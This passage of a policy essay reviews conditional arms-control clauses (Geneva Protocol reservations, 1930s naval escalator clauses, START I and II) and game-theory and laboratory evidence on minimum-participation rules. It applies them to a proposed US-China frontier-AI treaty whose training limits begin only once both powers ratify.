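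In September 1939 Britain and Germany exchanged assurances that each would observe the Geneva Protocol if the other did. Neither used gas in battle against the other, although both had large stocks. The United States also had a policy of using gas only in retaliation, although it had not yet joined the protocol and so was not legally bound by it.

The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s shows Article 21's two-way effect. Iraq had joined the protocol with the usual reservation, and Iran had joined without one. After Iraq began using chemical weapons in 1983, Iran could have relied on Iraq's reservation to justify using them in return. That prospect did not deter Iraq, which had far more of these weapons.

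A right to retaliate is also of little use to a government without the weapons, so the reservations gave states a reason to keep them. The protocol did not forbid possession, and by the early 1990s the United States and Russia together held roughly 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

Later treaties removed that reason. Under the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party gives up the weapons regardless of what other states do. The Trench contrasts the conventions' phrase "never under any circumstances" with the old reservations. A government that had promised never to have the weapons could hardly keep a right to retaliate with them. France withdrew its reservation in 1996 and Russia in 2001. Britain gave up its right to retaliate with biological weapons in 1991 and with chemical weapons in 2002.

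BNB Legal's *Geneva Protocol 1925* lists China and the United States among the states that still have reservations. The reservations now have little practical effect because both countries are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's inspectors protect against cheating, which the protocol never did. Governments took about seventy years to move from a conditional ban on use to an inspected ban on possession.

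### Escalator clauses in the naval treaties

The London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, largely stopped the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy from building new battleships until the end of 1936. France and Italy would not accept its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so those limits applied only to the other three.

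The three protected themselves with an escalator clause. If one of them thought that new warships built by a country not bound by these limits endangered its security, it could exceed its own limits after telling the other two what it planned and why. The other two could then raise their own limits in proportion. In July 1936 Britain used the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

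By then Japan was leaving the system. It wanted a fleet as large as the American or British one, and it walked out of a new London conference in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without it that March. They could not agree to cap the number of ships while Japan was free to build as many as it liked, so they limited the size and guns of each ship instead. A battleship could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 14 inches.

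Both limits had an escape clause. The 14-inch limit on guns would rise to 16 inches if either Japan or Italy, the other parties to an earlier naval treaty, had not agreed to it by April 1937. Japan refused in March, and the United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain was already building ships with 14-inch guns and went ahead with them.

Article 25 allowed each party to depart from the treaty's limits if a non-party authorised, constructed or acquired a ship that exceeded them. A party could do so only "if, and to the extent to which" it thought its security required, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. It first had to notify the other parties, and the parties then had three months to consult on keeping the departures small.

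In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say. The governments treated the refusal as sufficient evidence that it was, gave notice at the end of March, and agreed in June to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 for the time being. Japan had in fact begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937.

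The escalator clauses did not change Japan's plans. Its navy intended to build ships so large that the American and British ones could not match them, so allowing its rivals to build slightly larger ships did little to deter it. The clauses were more useful to the treaty's parties, which would hardly have signed fixed limits while Japan stayed outside. The consultations also gave them a new common maximum when they could have abandoned limits altogether. The treaty lasted until war broke out in September 1939, although by then its main limit rested on a guess about the size of Japanese ships that was much too low.

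### START I and Ukraine's nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union broke up that December, leaving weapons covered by the treaty in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

In May 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made the four former Soviet states parties to START I. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". START I would take effect on the final exchange of ratification instruments, according to the protocol's text, published by the Federation of American Scientists (1992), so any of the five states could delay it by not ratifying.

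Russia's parliament approved START I on 4 November 1992, on the condition that Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the other three former Soviet states had joined the NPT. It was worried mainly about Ukraine, where some politicians wanted to keep the nuclear weapons. One Russian deputy, Valery Menshikov, said the decision would "help Ukraine choose the right course", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Parliament Ratifies Strategic Arms Pact, 157-1* (1992). PIR Center's *Three Years in the Making* (2024) adds that the three states also had to agree with Russia on how to carry out START I.

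Belarus joined the NPT in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, set conditions. *Ukraine OKs Nuclear Arms Treaty but Limits Its Scope* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported that the Rada approved START I in November 1993 by 254 votes to 9, but with so many qualifications that the approval was ineffective. Pifer (2016), a former American ambassador to Ukraine, gives the fullest account in *The Trilateral Process*. Under the Rada's terms, Ukraine would have eliminated only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads on its territory. The Rada also claimed ownership of the weapons and demanded security guarantees, financial help and payment for the uranium in warheads that Russia had already removed.

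Russia and the United States met many of these demands. In a joint statement of January 1994 and the letters that went with it, the presidents of the three countries agreed that:

- Ukraine would send all its nuclear warheads to Russia. Russia would return the value of their uranium as reactor fuel, starting with fuel containing 100 tons of uranium for at least 200 warheads.
- Russia would also compensate Ukraine for the shorter-range weapons removed in 1992. The two governments later settled on writing off $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt.
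- The United States would give Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling missiles, bombers and silos. It also advanced Russia $60 million so that the fuel deliveries could begin.
- The United States, Russia and Britain would give Ukraine security assurances once it had joined the NPT and START I was in force.

The Rada dropped its conditions on 3 February 1994 and approved START I by 260 votes to 3, but it failed to approve joining the NPT. Kazakhstan joined the NPT eleven days later, and without Russia's condition the five states could soon have exchanged instruments and left Ukraine's NPT membership until later. Instead, START I took effect only on 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the NPT.

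Even then, Russia would not accept the Rada's resolution because it did not make clear whether Ukraine was joining as a nuclear or a non-nuclear state. According to the Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process*, the negotiators resolved this last dispute by attaching a note from Ukraine's president.

Russia's condition was one of several pressures on Ukraine. The Ukrainian government had already concluded that keeping the weapons would cost billions of dollars and damage relations with the West, and Washington had wanted them gone since 1991. Russia's condition gave the United States another reason to get involved. An account on Middle East Transparent lists concern about START I's entry into force among the American reasons for joining the talks between Ukraine and Russia.

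The bargain has turned out badly for Ukraine. American officials had insisted on political assurances, partly because they did not want to submit a treaty to the Senate. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded in 2022. A government facing a similar condition today would probably demand firmer promises in return.

### START II and missile defence

The United States and Russia signed START II in January 1993. It would have limited each country to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry several warheads each. The US Senate approved it in 1996. The Arms Control Association recounted that the Duma, the lower house of Russia's new parliament, repeatedly postponed a vote, including after American air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Yugoslavia in 1999. The Duma approved the treaty on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131,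 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000).

Russia's approval of START II came with conditions, which the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* reproduces. Under Article 9 of the Russian law, Russia would not exchange the instruments of ratification needed to bring START II into force until the United States had ratified a package of agreements from 1997. Some of these clarified the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited both countries' defences against long-range missiles since 1972. Article 2 allowed Russia to withdraw from START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Russia's obligations therefore depended on American conduct both before and after START II took effect.

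Many Russian politicians disliked START II because Russia had a larger share of its warheads than the United States did on the missiles to be banned, and would have needed many expensive new missiles to keep level (Boese, 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). They came to see the treaty as a way to protect the ABM Treaty. The conditions therefore probably helped to win the Duma's approval, but they also made entry into force depend on the US Senate approving the 1997 agreements, which the Duma could not control. Many Republican senators wanted to build missile defences, and President Clinton never submitted the agreements on the ABM Treaty to the Senate.

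Vladimir Putin, then acting president, said on the day of the Duma's vote that Russia relied on the United States "making a similar constructive choice" (Putin, 2000). The next American president, George W. Bush, chose to pursue missile defence, and the United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. Russia's foreign ministry declared the following day that Russia no longer had a duty to refrain from defeating START II's object and purpose (statement reproduced in Acronym Institute: *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14*, 2002).

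Neither government seemed to regret the loss of START II much. Bellona (2002) reported that Russia's defence minister denied his country was retaliating, on the grounds that American missile defence existed only in "virtual space". In May the two presidents had signed another treaty, which would bring each side below 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. It left out START II's main achievement, the ban on missiles with several warheads, and Russia could now keep its old missiles of this type in service for longer.

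Russia's conditions left no way for START II to take effect, even in a weaker form, if the United States refused to meet them. An American official told Boese that the conditions had "made it impossible" for the treaty to enter into force, a view that suited the U.S. government because it had just refused to meet them.

### Why Ukraine joined and the others did not

| Condition | Trigger | Result |
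|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention, 1907 | Any belligerent is not a party | Rules technically inapplicable in the First World War |
| Geneva Protocol reservations | An enemy is not a party, or it or its allies break the ban | Permission to retaliate, until unconditional bans replaced it |
| Naval treaties, 1930 and 1936 | An outsider's building, or its refusal of the gun limit | Parties raised their limits; Japan stayed out |
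| START I, 1992 | Three states join the NPT | All three joined and START I took effect |
| START II, 2000 | The United States ratifies the 1997 agreements | The United States did not, and START II never took effect |

Russia threatened to withhold its own ratification in both START cases. Ukraine was poor, newly independent and anxious for good relations with the West. Russia was asking for something Ukraine had already promised, and the United States was helping to pay for it. The United States was under no such pressure in 2000, when Russia asked it to accept lasting limits on missile defence in return for cuts that Russia, short of money, might have to make anyway. Withholding ratification can move a rival only if the rival wants the treaty more than what it would have to give up.

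The naval clauses and the Geneva reservations required much less. A rival could ignore them without stopping the treaty, and the other parties were then allowed to respond. This is a poor way to recruit a rival, but it lets cautious governments accept limits they would otherwise refuse. The naval clauses had the advantage of keeping the response proportionate, since parties had to consult first and could exceed a limit only as far as they thought necessary. Under the Hague clause, by contrast, the absence of one small state could stop every rule from applying to anyone.

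Governments also respond to a rival's conduct even when they haven't reserved the right to do so. Russia, for example, cited American conduct when it revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in 2023. A written condition at least gives the rival advance warning and can limit the response.

The terms of a condition matter less if nobody can tell whether the rival has triggered it. In 1938 the naval powers had to infer from Japan's silence that it was building battleships larger than the treaty allowed, and they underestimated the *Yamato* by more than 15,000 tons. An AI training run would be even easier to hide than a battleship.

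## The case for AI obligations that depend on the rival's accession

An AI treaty could make only its most demanding duties depend on whether a rival has joined. The United States and China would each ratify when ready and accept lighter duties at once, such as warning other countries of serious incidents. Their limits on frontier AI would begin only when both had joined. This would keep the main protection of a two-power clause, that neither power has to restrict its companies before the other joins, without letting either power stop other states from bringing the treaty into force.

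### A model clause

A short version might read:

1. This treaty enters into force 90 days after 20 states have ratified it.
2. From then on, each party shall report its large training runs to the secretariat and warn the other parties of serious AI incidents.
3. Article 5, which limits training runs, applies only while the United States and China are both parties and neither has a reservation to that article. It first applies 90 days after the later of their two ratifications.
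4. Any other party may declare that it will apply Article 5 sooner.

Suppose that 20 other states have ratified, so the treaty is in force.

| Which power has ratified | United States | China | The other 20 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Reports, warnings and training limits | Reports, warnings and training limits | Reports, warnings and training limits |
| Only the United States | Reports and warnings | No duties | Reports and warnings; limits only if they choose |
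| Only China | No duties | Reports and warnings | Reports and warnings; limits only if they choose |
| Neither | No duties | No duties | Reports and warnings; limits only if they choose |

Drafters could get similar results by putting the limits in a separate protocol that required ratification by both powers, but a government could then join the main treaty and ignore the protocol. Under the model clause, ratifying the treaty already includes consent to the limits, so China's ratification would start the American limits without another vote in the Senate. However, senators would have to accept the limits in principle before they knew whether China would.

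The lighter duties must be undemanding enough for one power to accept alone. Incident warnings probably are, since Treasury Secretary Bessent was ready to propose them to Beijing in October 2026, according to The News' *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Reports on training runs are more sensitive, so the secretariat could keep American reports confidential until China began to report too.

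### How close current AI proposals come

No government or AI company appears to have proposed limits that begin when a rival joins a treaty. Wagman makes a similar proposal, calling for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust between the United States and China. Salib and Goldstein would threaten trade restrictions to press China into a mutual deal, but the threat would not be a term of the deal. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in which a pause depends on unacceptable risk, not on what a rival has signed.

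In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years in training new frontier models. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training. Two of the researchers described the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. They want a global pause rather than national limits that take effect only once a rival joins.

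On 30 November Amodei published an outline for American legislation. It includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. As reported, none of his limits depends on China, although he opposes a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Congress could turn such a rule into a conditional offer by requiring 60 days now and 90 once China adopted the same wait.

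### Why both powers might still wait

The model clause removes the danger of being bound alone, but a government that ratified first would still spend political effort and give up a bargaining chip. Suppose each power gains 4 from mutual limits and loses 1 by ratifying. Going first is then better than never ratifying only if the rival is more than 25 per cent likely to follow. If each government thinks the other is less likely than that to follow, neither ratifies, although each would be 3 better off if both did.

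The two governments could avoid waiting in public for each other by depositing their ratifications on the same day, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for three arms control treaties. But each would need domestic approval beforehand, and a Senate vote is public, so the United States would still reveal its position early if its approval came first.

Another option is for the depositary to hold each power's instrument until both arrive. Each government could then act on its own timetable, and the depositary could keep confidential whose instrument it had. But neither power would owe even the lighter duties until the second instrument arrived, so it would be better for each to deposit its main ratification immediately and have the depositary hold only its acceptance of the training limits. The governments would also have to settle whether they could withdraw an instrument while it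 was being held. If they could do so freely, the offer would give the rival little assurance, but otherwise a new president might inherit a promise that the rival could activate at any time.

An expiry date would deal with that last problem. If the American offer lapsed unless China accepted it within, say, three years, China could not treat it as permanently available. But the deadline has to leave time for domestic approval. The Senate took 41 months to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a three-year offer would have expired before it voted. A government can also renew an expired offer, and a rival that expects renewal has less reason to hurry.

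### Promises of the form "I will if you will"

Economists have studied conditional promises mainly for climate policy, where countries are tempted to free-ride. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains their appeal through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If one player promises to cooperate regardless, the other still gains by cheating. Promising to cooperate only if the other player does can remove that temptation.

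*Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with ten players who have $10 each. A referee doubles whatever they put into a common pot and shares it equally, so each dollar returns 20 cents to every player. If players pay what they pledged, each dollar costs its giver 80 cents, and a selfish player gives nothing. If the referee instead makes everyone pay only as much as the lowest pledge, pledging $10 becomes safe, because a player will pay it only if all the others do. Selfish players therefore pledge everything, and each ends up with $20.

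The lowest-pledge rule also gives every player a veto. A player who gained nothing from the pot would pledge $0, and the other nine would be left with the $10 they started with. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes a similar effect when players promise to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down: one player who refuses to contribute brings everyone's contributions down to zero. This makes free-riding pointless, but it does not help if a player refuses because they don't want the pot funded at all.

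Cramton and colleagues propose a climate agreement with a common minimum price on carbon emissions, set by supermajority vote so that willing countries can go ahead without the others. An AI treaty could also go ahead without a reluctant small state, but not without China if the United States would accept limits only alongside China.

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries make conditional promises in their own laws, without negotiating a treaty first. In its example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 gigatonnes a year. B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the worldwide total reaches 30. The offers add up to 34, so all four become binding at once.

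If D never passed its law, the other three could reach a total of only 26, so B and C would owe nothing. A would also owe nothing, because it would have no cuts to match. The conditions would therefore have made D a holdout. B and C could avoid this by requiring a total of 25 instead.

Heitzig's *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) helps explain why mutual waiting can last. It proves that if players change their offers one at a time, any outcome at least as good for everyone as no deal can be stable, including no deal itself. If players can change their offers together, the only stable outcomes are those in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. This is an argument for direct talks between Washington and Beijing, since separate offers could leave them without a deal.

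The evidence from simulations is limited. Heitzig simulated three countries revising their climate laws, one country a year, and nearly all of the 100 runs came close to an efficient outcome within 30 years. Thirty years would be far too slow for frontier AI. Heitzig and colleagues also tried their mechanism in a more detailed model of the climate and the economy, but they called the results "mixed and somewhat inconclusive" and did not rely on them.

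A real-world model for such obligations is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. American states that join it promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined. The first state joined in 2007, and the compact has still not taken effect. A conditional promise can therefore protect its makers for many years without achieving its purpose.

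### Laboratory tests

People seem to cooperate more when they can attach conditions to their promises. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, put 195 participants, mostly students, into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, players could keep 10 points or invest them in a project that gave 6 points to every member of the group. Investing therefore left a player 4 points worse off than keeping the points, but if all five invested, each received 30.

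In some groups, players could only choose whether to invest. In others, they could offer to invest only if at least one, two, three or four others did. A computer then picked the largest set of investors whose conditions were all met. Contributions were similar under the two rules at first but diverged in the last ten rounds.

| What players knew | Invested under the conditional rule | Invested under the ordinary rule |
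|---|---|---|
| How much everyone gained from the project | 93% | 60% |
| Only how much they themselves gained | 81% | 53% |

In the version where players knew only their own gains, each had a 20 per cent chance of gaining nothing from the project, and the percentages exclude players who gained nothing. Cooperation under the conditional rule dropped sharply at the end of this version because some players tried to free-ride on groups that had been cooperating, and the other members' promises depended on theirs.

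Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, proved that every stable outcome under this kind of rule is efficient if players improve their position step by step and avoid offers that others could exploit. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, ran a later experiment in which players chose how much to give as well as whether to give. Almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient when players knew one another's gains, but when they did not, ordinary voluntary giving worked just as well. The second result is more worrying for an AI treaty because neither Washington nor Beijing knows how much the other values mutual limits.

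Conditional pledges have also had a small success outside the laboratory. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026), a preliminary paper, reports on a fundraiser for Ukraine that raised more than €60,000. People promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much. The paper also cites an experiment in which a conditional rule worked in groups of up to 15.

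These tests have two important limits as evidence about treaties. The computer enforced every promise in Reischmann's experiment, so the results bear on whether governments would make conditional promises, not on whether they would keep them. Also, a group of five could still do well if one member refused, but if the United States or China refuses, the other has no rival commitment to match.

### Why accession is easier to check than conduct

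If a country's limits begin when its rival accedes, it can tell when they start without intelligence work, because the depositary's records of ratifications, reservations and withdrawals are public. If the American limits depended instead on whether China was restraining its developers, somebody would have to look for hidden training runs.

Large training runs would be hard to hide. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the group behind the ten-year pause, says that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A small model trained on a single computer might be impossible to detect. The hardest cases would probably be runs just over the limit, where inspectors might disagree about what they had seen.

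Even good monitoring can produce false alarms. Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each quarter of wrongly reporting a breach by a power that is complying fully. Over three years, or twelve quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. If they monitor both powers independently, there are 24 chances of error, and the figure rises to about 71 per cent. If any alarm released the other power from its limits, the agreement would probably break down within three years even though neither power had cheated.

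Requiring a second, independent check to confirm each breach would greatly reduce false alarms. If each check had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, both would be wrong together only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the three-year risk for the two powers would fall to about 6 per cent. But inspectors would also miss more real breaches. If each check caught 80 per cent of them, only 64 per cent would be caught by both. The checks might also be prone to the same errors, which would make the second one less useful.

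Accession is the better condition for starting the limits, but a party can still cheat after joining, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI treaty would therefore need a rule for suspending the limits after a breach. Given the false-alarm figures, this rule should probably require a confirmed finding and a period of consultation.

### Delay, timing and bad faith

A president could ratify the treaty, take credit for it and keep backing larger training runs while blaming Beijing for the delay. Those runs would probably go ahead without the clause too. The greater danger is that companies would get used to waiting for their rivals and restrain themselves less. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, without requiring a Chinese company to do the same. The treaty could at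 least state that suspended limits do not excuse anyone from domestic safety rules.

To discourage companies from rushing to finish large training runs before the limits took effect, drafters could apply Article 5 to the continued use of any model trained after the treaty opened for signature.

Whichever power ratified second would control when the other's limits started. China could wait until its own companies had completed a large training run, then ratify while an American company was halfway through one. The 90 days' notice in the model clause would reduce the disruption, and the treaty could let developers finish runs they had already registered. An expiry date on the American offer would also give China less time to choose when to ratify.

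A government that suspends its obligations until its rival joins can look insincere. Chinese officials could say that Washington had promised limits it never expected to apply, especially if those limits would preserve the American lead. The United States could answer that it had ratified and that China needed only to do the same, but this would persuade other governments only if China could reasonably accept the terms. Washington could make its offer more convincing by opening one of its data centres to the treaty's inspectors before China ratified, which would sacrifice little of its lead.

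## Does a listed-state clause cause deadlock or reveal refusal?

A state with a veto can demand concessions for giving it up, as Russia did before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Critics of listed-state clauses therefore argue that they cause deadlock, since a state that might have joined an ordinary treaty can hold out for a better offer. Defenders reply that the clauses only expose states that would have stayed out anyway. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban over doubts about warhead reliability and monitoring, and it could have had the same doubts if the treaty had required ratification by any 65 states instead of listed ones.

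The critics' view is a reason to leave the United States and China off any list in an AI treaty. If the defenders are right, dropping the clause would not get either country to join, though it might still help everyone else.

### A game between two powers

Suppose that a power loses 10 by limiting frontier AI, and that its restraint gives each of the two powers, itself included, a benefit of 7. If both restrain themselves, each gains 14 and loses 10, for a net gain of 4. If only one does, it ends up with −3 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0.

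| Who ratifies | Treaty binds the first ratifier at once | Two-power clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 each | 4 each |
| Only one | −3 for the ratifier, 7 for the other | 0 each |
| Neither | 0 each | 0 each |

If the treaty binds the first ratifier at once, the United States does better by staying out, whatever China does. It gets 7 instead of 4 if China ratifies, and 0 instead of −3 if China does not. China faces the same choice, so both stay out and get 0.

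Under a two-power clause, the United States gets a payoff of 4 if both it and China ratify, and 0 otherwise. Ratifying is therefore never worse than staying out and sometimes better, which game theorists call a weakly dominant choice. But if ratifying does even slight political damage, staying out can be the better choice when China seems unlikely to ratify.

If one power's cost rises to 15, mutual restraint would leave this reluctant power with −1, so it refuses to ratify, and the clause keeps the treaty from binding anyone. The willing power gets 0. Without the clause it could have ratified alone, but that would have left it with −3, so it would have stayed out too. The clause therefore hasn't prevented any restraint between the two powers that would otherwise have happened.

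A clause requiring both the United States and China to ratify harms other countries that could have gained by going ahead. Suppose three smaller states want to test the AI models sold in one another's markets. Each state's testing costs it 2 and gives each of the three a benefit of 1, so if all three test, each receives 3 and ends up 1 better off. A treaty that needed any three ratifications would let them start. If it needs both powers, the three states get nothing until the reluctant power changes its mind.

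Requiring every listed state to ratify before the treaty takes effect could also persuade the reluctant power to join. If the smaller states' testing were worth 2 to that power, full participation would leave it 1 better off, and it would lose the benefit of their testing if it refused. If any three ratifications were enough, it would get that benefit without joining.

### Payments, other states and mistaken beliefs

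The game does not allow the powers to pay each other. The willing power gains 4 from mutual restraint and the reluctant one loses 1, so a payment of 2 would leave both better off. A power whose cost is below 14 should join without payment, and one whose cost is between 14 and 18 should join if paid. If the cost is above 18, the willing power would not offer enough.

A power that would ratify for a payment of 10 can claim that it needs 15 and collect the larger amount. Cope and Morrow studied this problem in *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations* using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies when people will reveal private information. In their model, states reveal how they would trade one issue against another but not the minimum terms they need for ratification. Negotiators therefore cannot always tell a state that needs a concession from one that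 wants it but would ratify without it.

Holdout risk between the United States and China exists with or without a clause requiring both to join. Neither can have mutual restraint without the other's consent, so either could demand concessions in return for joining. The clause adds leverage over third countries, which might offer concessions so that their own cooperation can begin.

A state without a veto can also hold out for payment. India, which was planning to expand its production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, at first resisted joining the Montreal Protocol, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India joined after the parties had set up a fund for developing countries, by which time the protocol was already in force. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* examines more than 200 global environmental treaties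 and finds more evidence that assistance raises participation than that demanding terms lower it. Its data cover ratifications by all states, most of which are much easier to help with money than the United States or China.

Third countries also influence whether a treaty spreads. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* argues that a powerful state that prefers the status quo should discourage others from ratifying. Such a state has less need to lobby if its own refusal can stop the treaty. Influence can also help a treaty. The Mershon Center's *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019) describes research on how countries follow the United States and others in ratifying.

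Finally, the game assumes that both powers know what restraint is worth. A government that valued each power's restraint at 4 instead of 7 would expect to lose 2 from a deal that would in fact leave it 4 better off. It would refuse sincerely, but might join without any payment if it saw new evidence of danger. Leicht and Singer think this could happen in Beijing.

### The theory of minimum participation rules

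Economists have studied these rules mostly for environmental treaties. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) looked for the best number of ratifications to require for a climate agreement. They found that this number changes little with circumstances, and that a large pool of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. Their result is more useful for a rule that counts ratifications than for a list of two countries, where no other country can replace one that refuses.

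Carraro and colleagues asked whether countries would choose a minimum-participation rule for themselves. In their model, countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally decide how much to do. They agree on a minimum that sustains a partial coalition, and even some countries that do not intend to sign accept it, probably because outsiders also benefit when more of the others join. Support for a strict clause during negotiations is therefore poor evidence that a state means to ratify. China, for example, supported a strict clause in the test ban treaty but has not ratified the treaty.

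The main objection is that a minimum participation rule deters free riders only if the remaining countries would do nothing without them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), citing work by Scott Barrett and others, judged that this threat to do nothing is not credible in the vast majority of cases. The remaining countries could usually still gain by acting together, so a state that refused could expect them to write a new treaty without it. The IPCC added that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum, so one more refusal would not stop those treaties.

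The threat to do nothing is much more believable between two powers. In the game above, a power that went ahead alone would lose 3, so it has good reason to carry out the threat. The threat is less believable from the smaller states, which could set up their own testing agreement as soon as they lost patience. A two-power clause is therefore most credible for limits that neither power would accept alone, and least credible for duties that other countries would find useful even without the two powers.

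Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argues that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or enforce their agreements, but can coordinate fairly easily, meaning that they do what they expect others to do. This suggests designing treaties so that each state wants to join if it expects others to. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions partly achieved this. As more countries joined, the market for those outside shrank until joining became the better choice. A two-power clause also makes ratifying safer for a state that expects its rival to ratify, but it cannot create that expectation. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) likewise describes minimum participation rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

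### Experiments with chosen rules

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) tested the theory on 72 people in groups of six, with each group playing 20 rounds. The players first voted on how many members an agreement would need, and could see one another's votes as they changed them. The most popular number became the rule. Each player then decided whether to join, knowing how many others had joined or refused. If enough joined, every member had to contribute. Otherwise, nobody contributed.

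A player who did nothing earned 10. Contributing cost 10 and typically gave all six players 4.5 each. In half of the groups, every contribution counted, so full membership paid best, at 27 per player. In the other half, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so with three members, each member would earn 13.5 and each outsider 23.5. Players with purely financial motives should choose a rule requiring six members in the first case and three in the second, and join whenever the agreement needs them.

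The researchers also varied whether the players had equal stakes. In the groups with unequal stakes, half the players gained 5 from each useful contribution and the other half gained 4. The results below combine the groups with equal and unequal stakes.

| Result | Every contribution counted | Only three contributions counted |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a rule of six | 61% | 27% |
| Votes for a rule of three | 5% | 43% |
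| Agreements formed under a rule of six | 82 of 86 | 22 of 31 |
| Agreements formed under a rule of three | 4 of 6 | 28 of 59 |
| Rounds with any agreement | 85% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When everyone stood to gain a lot, giving all six players a veto rarely caused deadlock. Groups that chose a minimum of six players reached agreement 95 per cent of the time. Average earnings were much higher than in three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum rule, whose groups earned between 22 and 60.5 per cent of the maximum.

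The rule of three failed more than half the time when only three contributions counted. In 29 of the 31 failures, a player who had voted for three or more members refused to join when the agreement needed them. Eighteen of these players had voted for the rule of three. By refusing, each typically gave up 3.5, and the three people who would have been free riders lost 13.5 each.

McEvoy and colleagues explain this with inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Suppose a player's satisfaction falls by some fraction of the other five players' average lead. In an agreement of three, each member is 10 behind each of the three outsiders and level with the other two members, so the average lead is 6. A player will refuse the 3.5 gain if the fraction is more than about 0.58 (3.5 ÷ 6). Such a player might still vote for the rule, hoping to benefit from outside while others join.

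A government might also reject a treaty that would benefit it if a rival would gain more by staying out. A clause requiring both the United States and China to ratify before the treaty takes effect removes this reason for either to reject it because of the other, though either might still object to free riding by a third country.

Unequal gains can also make a veto more likely to block an agreement. When only three contributions counted, groups with equal stakes formed an agreement all 12 times they adopted the rule of six. Groups with unequal stakes did so only 10 times out of 19. In those groups, three players would have gained 5 each from full membership and the other three only 2 each. The United States and China would probably not gain equally from an AI treaty either. But each version of the experiment had only three groups, so one group that often failed to agree could account for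 much of the difference.

Other experiments by McEvoy support the same conclusion. McEvoy (2008) found that contributions fell when coalition members could cheat and had to pay for enforcement, but rose significantly when everyone had to join before a coalition could form. *Not It* studied coalitions that left room for free riders and found that players opted out faster when free riding paid more.

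These experiments support the view that a veto does little harm among willing participants, but they do not test how states exploit a veto. In the 2011 experiment, full membership was profitable for every player, so no player's costs were high enough to justify refusing it. Players also could not demand a payment. Each group chose its own rule, so the groups that chose six may have been more cooperative to begin with.

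### Comparing the treaties

The record of real treaties shows no clear advantage for any kind of rule. Years in the table run from the date each treaty opened for signature.

| Treaty | Participation rule | Years to entry into force | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Three named states | 0.2 | United States an original party; China never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named states and 40 others | 1.7 | United States an original party; China joined in 1992 |
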